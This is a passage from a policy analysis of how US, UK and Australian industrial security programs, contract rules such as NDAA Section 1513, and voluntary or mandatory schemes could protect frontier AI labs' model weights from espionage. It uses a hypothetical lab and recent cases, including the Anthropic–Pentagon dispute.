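| Physical security | Government approves the room | Halden and the data centre decide |
| Computer security | Government approves the network | Halden decides |
| Inspection | DCSA, sometimes without notice | Normally none by the government |
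| Insider-threat monitoring | Covers the cleared engineers | Required only for cleared engineers who also work there |
| Foreign ownership measures | Designed to protect this material | May help, by limiting an investor's power over the company |

A spy who wanted the weights would not need to get into the room. The government would have made sure that Halden locked up the Secret assessment of how dangerous the model was, but it would have let Halden decide how to protect the model itself.

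Clearance would still give the weights some protection. Halden's senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official would all have passed government vetting, and they probably make decisions about the cluster too. The six engineers would also be subject to automated record checks for as long as they remained eligible, which would be most useful if they were among the 20 people who could copy the weights. But Halden couldn't put the other 14 forward for clearance just to have them vetted.

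Halden would have to run an insider-threat program and report adverse information about its cleared staff. It might also ask the people it hired to look for suspicious behaviour to monitor the cluster, although the program would not require this.

The review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) could matter more, because it examines the whole company. If DCSA required Halden to keep a foreign investor's representatives out of certain decisions, the investor would have a harder time reaching anything sensitive, including the weights. But such measures are meant to protect classified information and contract performance. An investor with no access to the Secret results might still be entitled to detailed reports on how Halden trains its models.

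Halden could also lose much of this benefit by putting its government work in a subsidiary. If DCSA excluded the parent company, the managers who controlled the weights would need no clearance.

Cleared contractors must tell the FBI about suspected espionage at any of their locations, so Halden would have to report a spy who was copying weights from the cluster even if nothing classified was missing. The rules on reporting computer intrusions are narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations singles out "classified covered information systems," which handle protected information created by or for the Defense Department, and a break-in at the cluster would not involve such a system.

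Clearance could also make the weights slightly less safe. The room would take money and staff time that Halden might otherwise spend on the cluster, and holding government secrets would give foreign spies another reason to target the company. The net effect is hard to estimate because there is little public evidence on whether cleared firms protect their own trade secrets better than similar firms without clearances. It is probably positive but small, and much less than the benefit of applying the rules for Secret material to the weights.

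### Classifying a model or taking control of it

If the government bought the model outright or took over the lab, the weights would meet the ownership condition and an official could classify them.

A president could instead amend the 2009 order to remove the condition, but that alone might achieve little. The order's sanctions apply to government staff and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They would not apply to a lab with no such tie to the government, and the president would probably need a statute to compel that lab to comply.

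Classification would also be very disruptive. The data centre would need government approval, and everyone with access to the weights would need a clearance, which would exclude most foreign researchers. They would also have to meet the need-to-know requirement, which the White House order defines as requiring the information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer improving Halden's model for hospitals would not meet that definition. Classification therefore suits a model that the government commissions and keeps for itself, but it would be nearly unworkable for one that millions of people use every day.

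### Writing weight security into a contract

A government can require a supplier to protect its weights without classifying them. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025, takes this approach. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI systems the Pentagon acquires, and then to change the department's procurement rules so that contractors must follow it.

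The section names model weights and also covers source code, training data, the methods used to develop the system and the software used to evaluate it. Because it extends to components involved in developing and deploying a system, its requirements could apply to a lab's commercial cluster if the weights are on it, in which case an accredited room for classified files would not be enough.

The requirements must be proportionate to the risk of theft or tampering and give priority to the most capable systems. The strictest ones should provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command and similar work. This is a high standard for a commercial lab. The Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives the department a reason to set weaker requirements.

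The section's text has two gaps. Its passage on insider threats mentions only the Defense Department's own workforce, although the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security and so could include lab employees. The section also applies only to systems that the department acquires. If a lab sold the Pentagon last year's model and kept a stronger one for internal research, the rules would probably not cover the stronger model's weights unless the two models shared components.

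Progress on the framework has been slow. Crowell & Moring's law firm summary *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for an update due on 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* later noted that the date had passed. It is unclear whether the department sent the update on time, and the department does not appear to have published a framework by early December 2026.

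Congress told the department to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a tiered set of security requirements for defence contractors. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), the decision followed government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work. The US Department of Defense (2026) told contracting officers to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts.

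Contractors must still follow an existing federal security standard and assess themselves against it, but they will not need the outside certification the Pentagon had planned (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

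The suspension doesn't cancel Section 1513, because the department can draw on other standards, but it does make a quick result unlikely. Finalising CMMC took from the 2020 defence act until autumn 2025. If the department also applied self-assessment to AI, labs would judge for themselves whether they could keep out foreign intelligence services, and they might easily overrate their own security.

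Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill in the autumn of 2026 that could take effect sooner. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and training, and confirm at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and a serious vulnerability within seven days. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

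The bill would mostly produce information, since its security guidance would be voluntary. Reporting a theft within 72 hours wouldn't recover the stolen weights, but it could help officials warn other labs. A company that had to list everyone with access to its weights might also decide that too many people had access.

Both measures depend on a sale or a similar agreement. Section 1513 applies to an entity with "a contract or other agreement" under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI that the department has acquired. Halden would not be covered if it only lent the NSA a model to test, because the department would not have acquired it. Crowell & Moring expect the requirements to influence security standards beyond defence work. That is plausible for a lab that sells to the Pentagon and would rather run one secure cluster than two, but Halden would have no contractual reason to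 pay to meet the requirements.

Suppliers can also leave or be shut out. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May 2026 agreements on classified networks after a dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models. Vincent reported that the dispute was still going on in October. A lab's weights are just as attractive to thieves after the lab loses the Pentagon's business, but the Pentagon can no longer protect them through a contract. A law that covered all frontier developers would still apply to the lab.

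## Which model could reach a frontier lab with no government contract

Few real labs resemble Halden, the hypothetical lab that sells only to businesses and the public. By late 2026, most leading American AI developers had agreements with the Pentagon. But a lab can lose its government work quickly, as Anthropic nearly did that year, and new labs start without any.

### Labs with and without government contracts

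In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In May 2026 eight companies agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). Some of these companies are better known for chips or computing services than for frontier models. At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

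Anthropic is on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. Meta is on neither, so it is the clearest candidate for a large American lab with no defence contract. It did take part in the August talks about the government's testing framework, though.

A lab's absence from the two lists is weak evidence that it has no government business. The lists don't cover civilian or intelligence contracts, and the Pentagon can get a model through another company. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's models on partners' platforms in March 2025, four months before it signed its own agreement with the lab. The number of frontier labs with no government business may therefore be one or two, or even zero.

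### What happened to Anthropic

Anthropic had entered the American program by the ordinary route. DCSA granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to remove those two restrictions.

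On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Other agencies followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, issued stop-work orders to the company.

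The Pentagon made two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust the company not to tamper with future models, but Lin found no concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

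In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology fell within the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

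Even a complete legal victory would not guarantee Anthropic any government work. Lin's order lets agencies end their contracts by lawful means, and Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to make that move.

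Anthropic appears to have kept its clearance despite the dispute. In August it was advertising for a specialist to join the team that manages its facility clearances and its defence and intelligence contracts, which suggests but doesn't prove that DCSA had left the clearance in place. The designations restrict what the Pentagon and its contractors buy, while DCSA decides on clearances under separate rules. But those rules require a continuing need for access, so Anthropic could lose its clearance if it lost all its classified work.

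The main weakness of protection that depends on a contract is that a lab can lose it quickly and for reasons unrelated to security. The vetting took 18 months, but the government went from an ultimatum to a ban in three days. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic could not have avoided it by guarding secrets better.

Anthropic continued to cooperate with the government outside ordinary purchasing. In April the company gave agencies access to Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and met White House officials to discuss it. But Lin had temporarily blocked the bans in March, so this doesn't show that the cooperation would have continued under them.

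### Four tests

A program can reach a lab only if the lab is allowed to join and would want to, and the state would accept it. The lab must also be able to leave, since a company with commercial customers will hesitate to take on duties it can't later give up. The table applies these tests to Halden.

| Test | US sponsorship | UK sponsorship | Australian membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it enter? | Yes, if a sponsor has an agreement with it that requires classified access | Doubtful without a contract, and it needs a British company and site | Only its Australian subsidiary, normally at Entry level |
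| Would it want to? | Probably, if it gets useful threat reports | Only for a particular project | Hardly, unless the subsidiary wants defence work |
| Would the state accept it? | If an agency wants to share secrets and its ownership passes review | If a department wants to share secrets and can get the site accredited | Possibly, but with low priority |
| Can it leave? | Yes, after returning or disposing of classified material | Yes, once the classified work ends | Yes, at any time |

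American sponsorship works best because it can admit the parent company, which holds the weights and employs the people who build the models. Anthropic's clearance also shows that DCSA will accept a frontier lab with large outside investors, but it is a poor guide to how DCSA would treat a lab with a large foreign shareholder. Anthropic told the appeals court that the only public companies holding 10% or more of its stock were Google and Amazon, which are both American.

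Australian membership is the only route a firm can start on its own, but the member would be Carrow, Halden's subsidiary in Sydney, not the lab itself. Britain requires both a sponsor and a local site, so its program is the hardest of the three for an American lab to enter.

A lab's ability to leave a program is a drawback for the state. Individuals must keep the government's secrets after their company leaves, but a lab that had promised to protect its own weights could relax its security the day after leaving unless an agreement required it to continue.

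### Why a lab might join or stay out

Labs had good reasons to want help against spies in 2026. In the autumn, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). In November, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most labs use, lost his post after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's board does not think she obtained company or national secrets, and China has denied any espionage. Constantin reported that Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities.

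Some of these are unproven allegations, and none involves a known theft of model weights, but they suggest that foreign governments try to gain access through people. An industrial security program could vet staff and warn managers about particular approaches. However, it would vet only those who need classified information, which might not have included the OpenAI engineer.

The labs are also buying protection for themselves. Ma cites data from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces, on counterintelligence hiring:

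| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin. The labs clearly want protection, but a lab that can hire former intelligence officers may see less reason to join a government program, even though it can't buy current classified information.

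The direct cost of joining would be modest for a large lab. Anthropic offered $220,000 to $340,000 for a facility security officer with at least ten years' experience and a current clearance for sensitive intelligence. The expense would be a greater burden for a small lab, which might also have trouble filling the post.

The indirect burdens are harder to estimate. A lab may have to reorganise its board or turn away foreign investors before it can enter a program, and most of its foreign researchers can't get clearances. If only a few cleared employees know why the company has changed its security, decisions will take longer and may cause resentment. Some labs already accept a slower exchange of ideas for the sake of secrecy, as Meta does with its closed building, but they choose where to impose that secrecy.

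After the Anthropic dispute, labs may worry most about government leverage. Anthropic estimated that the full bans would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. Halden has no defence revenue to lose, but it could lose commercial customers that also work for the military. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department later took a narrower view of the bans, telling the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

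Staying out of a program would not free Halden from government pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company took both offline. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Neither step depended on a facility clearance. A clearance would give officials one more thing to withdraw, and they would learn a lot about the company from the ownership review. These are reasons for caution, but remaining uncleared would give a lab that fears government power only limited protection.

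### RAND's comparison of voluntary and mandatory schemes

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to improve security at AI labs. They studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cyber security. They then rated each approach by the security it would achieve, how likely labs would be to comply, and how well it would spare the industry from burdens:

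| Approach | Security | Compliance | Sparing industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Mandatory standards would need a new law from Congress. They would cover every developer of high-risk models and involve inspections, break-in attempts by government testers, and penalties that could include a halt to operations. Authorization for federal use would cover only developers that want to sell to the government. The researchers expect such an opt-in scheme to cover fewer developers and perhaps set weaker standards, because a demanding standard would drive some developers away. They expect industry certification to give labs even less reason to join, since a lab that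 stayed out would risk only its reputation.

The ratings are expert judgments about schemes that nobody has built for AI, so the order matters more than the exact grades. Australia's experience supports the point about coverage. DISP has attracted far fewer members than officials once expected, even though membership can help a firm win defence work, an incentive Halden would not have.

The evidence on standards is less clear. Australia tightened its cyber standard while membership was formally voluntary, but many members needed to stay in the program to keep or win Defence contracts. Defence could therefore ask more of them than of a lab that isn't seeking its contracts.

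Frontier AI also differs from Australian defence supply in having very few firms. Officials could speak to every leading American lab in a week, which makes wide voluntary coverage more plausible. But a spy needs to steal only one frontier model, so if five labs joined a scheme and a sixth stayed out, the spy could concentrate on the sixth.

The researchers also make a fair case for voluntary schemes, which put less strain on small firms and are less likely to slow innovation. Developers who help write a standard may take it more seriously than one imposed on them, and they know which controls would work on their own systems. Cooperation can improve security in areas such as threat intelligence and staff vetting, even when it doesn't produce a common standard.

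### Military-grade security, cooperation and fear of the state

Anyone who thinks a stolen model could help an enemy kill many people has a strong reason to want military-grade security at every frontier lab. Ordinary commercial security is not designed to stop a determined intelligence service, and a lab may spend too little on security because it bears only part of the harm from a theft. Mitch and colleagues accept that strict government standards may be justified if decision-makers expect catastrophic harm. They also rate mandatory standards as the only one of their four approaches able to defend against hostile states.

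Supporters of voluntary cooperation can accept much of this and still doubt that a government knows how to secure a training cluster. The systems change quickly, so a law passed this year might set requirements that are out of date before inspectors arrive. Labs may also share more with officials who can't punish them for what they admit. This argument is strongest while the labs are improving their security on their own, and it would weaken if a lab ignored a serious vulnerability to keep up with its competitors. The RAND researchers note that a more measured view of AI's dangers also favours lighter arrangements.

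Others worry about how the state would use closer ties to the labs. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage open professional debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without findings or a fair process. By contrast, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the ruling gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand of a supplier of mission-critical AI. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Even on his view, Halden could refuse to sell, so the dispute mostly concerns labs that have chosen to be suppliers.

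Secrecy is a separate concern. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits in its AI contracts. The Intercept, which published Biddle's report, had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages on the 2025 deals, many of them heavily redacted. Industrial security programs would add to the secrecy. Britain, for example, forbids most publicity about which sites are cleared. If cleared employees learned from a classified test that their model was dangerous, they could not warn the public.

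Some of that secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of a lab's weaknesses would help thieves. But a government could disclose that it has an agreement with a lab, the agreement's general terms and the standard the lab must meet without revealing any of the lab's secrets. Opponents of state control would probably still object to a program that officials could use to punish a lab, so the grounds for ending an agreement matter as much as its secrecy.

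### Sponsorship without a purchase

In one design, an American or British agency would sponsor frontier labs under agreements to share threat information and test models. If the NSA signed such an agreement with Halden, it would commit to giving regular classified briefings and discussing the classified results of its tests. A few Halden employees would get clearances, and the company would build a secure room only if it needed to keep classified documents.

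Anthropic is a partial precedent. Its job advertisement *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* describes a role that supports both the industrial security program and the company's work with agencies to test its models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. But Anthropic also had contracts to sell its models, so it isn't an example of clearance through testing alone.

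The United States could probably do this without a new statute. Its regulations accept agreements that are not purchases, and the June 2026 memorandum on AI gives agencies a reason to help secure the labs. DCSA would need to revise its guidance to confirm that an AI security partnership can justify sponsorship. The agreement should also describe a continuing need for access, so that DCSA doesn't end the clearance between tests.

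Britain would have to change more of its policy. Its guidance for applicants ties site clearance to a contractual obligation to store classified material. A department could create that obligation without buying anything, because English law requires each side of a contract to provide something of value, which need not be money. The department might promise threat information, and the lab might promise to protect it and to run the department's tests. The government would also have to let the lab meet the personnel security rules without a defence contract and decide who accredits sites for civilian departments.

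The agreement should be separate from any sale and have its own grounds for termination, so that a dispute over a product would not automatically end the briefings. A separate agreement would not stop a president from ordering every agency to cut its ties with a lab, as Trump did in February. The lab could challenge such an order in court, but the split between the two Anthropic rulings makes the outcome hard to predict.

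**Staff.** Clearing half a dozen labs would add little to DCSA's workload, though reviewing their ownership could take unusually long. The sponsoring agency would need a small team that understands both intelligence and AI development, and such people are scarce. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeded supply.

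**Standards.** Existing rules would protect the government's secrets but not Halden's weights, so the agreement would need separate terms for the weights. It could limit how many people can copy them, require the lab to report a theft within 72 hours, and let government testers try to break into the cluster. Enforcing these terms would be awkward because the agency's main sanction would be to end the agreement, which would deprive a badly protected lab of the warnings it most needed. It would be better to keep sending urgent warnings and withdraw other benefits, such as help with vetting.

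### A membership tier for AI developers

The other design would let a firm apply without a sponsor, as Australia does, but would change what the program protects. Halden would ask to join and show where it kept its model weights and who had access to them. Officials would test its defences and assign it a level based on the attackers it could resist. Membership would not by itself entitle Halden to see classified information, so it would not have to prove that it had a use for any.

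A government could probably invite labs to join a voluntary scheme without legislation. Australia could start by revising its DISP policy, which currently requires applicants to want to supply Defence. Foreign parent companies would still be excluded, so an Australian scheme would do little to protect weights that an American lab keeps in the United States. A scheme for American labs makes most sense in the United States. It would need a new law if DCSA were to check employees who don't require clearances, and labs would probably want legal protection for the sensitive details in their applications. Britain could run a similar scheme for labs that keep weights there.

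CAISI already tests models for the Commerce Department and might be a suitable home for the program. The regulator in the RAND researchers' mandatory scheme would also sit within Commerce. An agency that buys nothing from the labs would be less able to use membership as leverage in a contract dispute. It would also have less counterintelligence experience, so it would need to borrow staff from the intelligence agencies.

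Australia reviewed no more than a handful of its early members, which shows how easily a membership scheme can admit more members than its inspectors can review. A scheme with ten labs could inspect every member each year, but inspecting a lab would be far harder than reviewing a small supplier's office network. The agency would also have to recruit people whom the labs might hire away at several times a government salary.

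**Standards.** The scheme would have to cover every system that holds the weights of released or unreleased models, including researchers' machines and rented data centres. It should also cover training methods. Its levels could follow RAND's five-level scale of attackers. A questionnaire would not be enough for the higher levels, where inspectors should try to steal a dummy file from the cluster.

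Halden would need a reason to join. The agency could offer red-team tests and help with staff checks, and it could let members advertise their level to customers. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the better protected one. Careful testing would then matter more, because an undeserved certificate would mislead both the bank and the government. Advertised levels might also show spies which labs were weakest, so the agency could publish only that a lab had met a minimum level.

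The agency could require a member to give six months' notice before leaving and to keep reporting thefts during that time. In the United States, it could also recommend that an intelligence agency sponsor members at the higher levels. Halden would then have a reason to improve the security of its weights before it asked to see the government's secrets. Labs at the lower levels could still receive declassified warnings.
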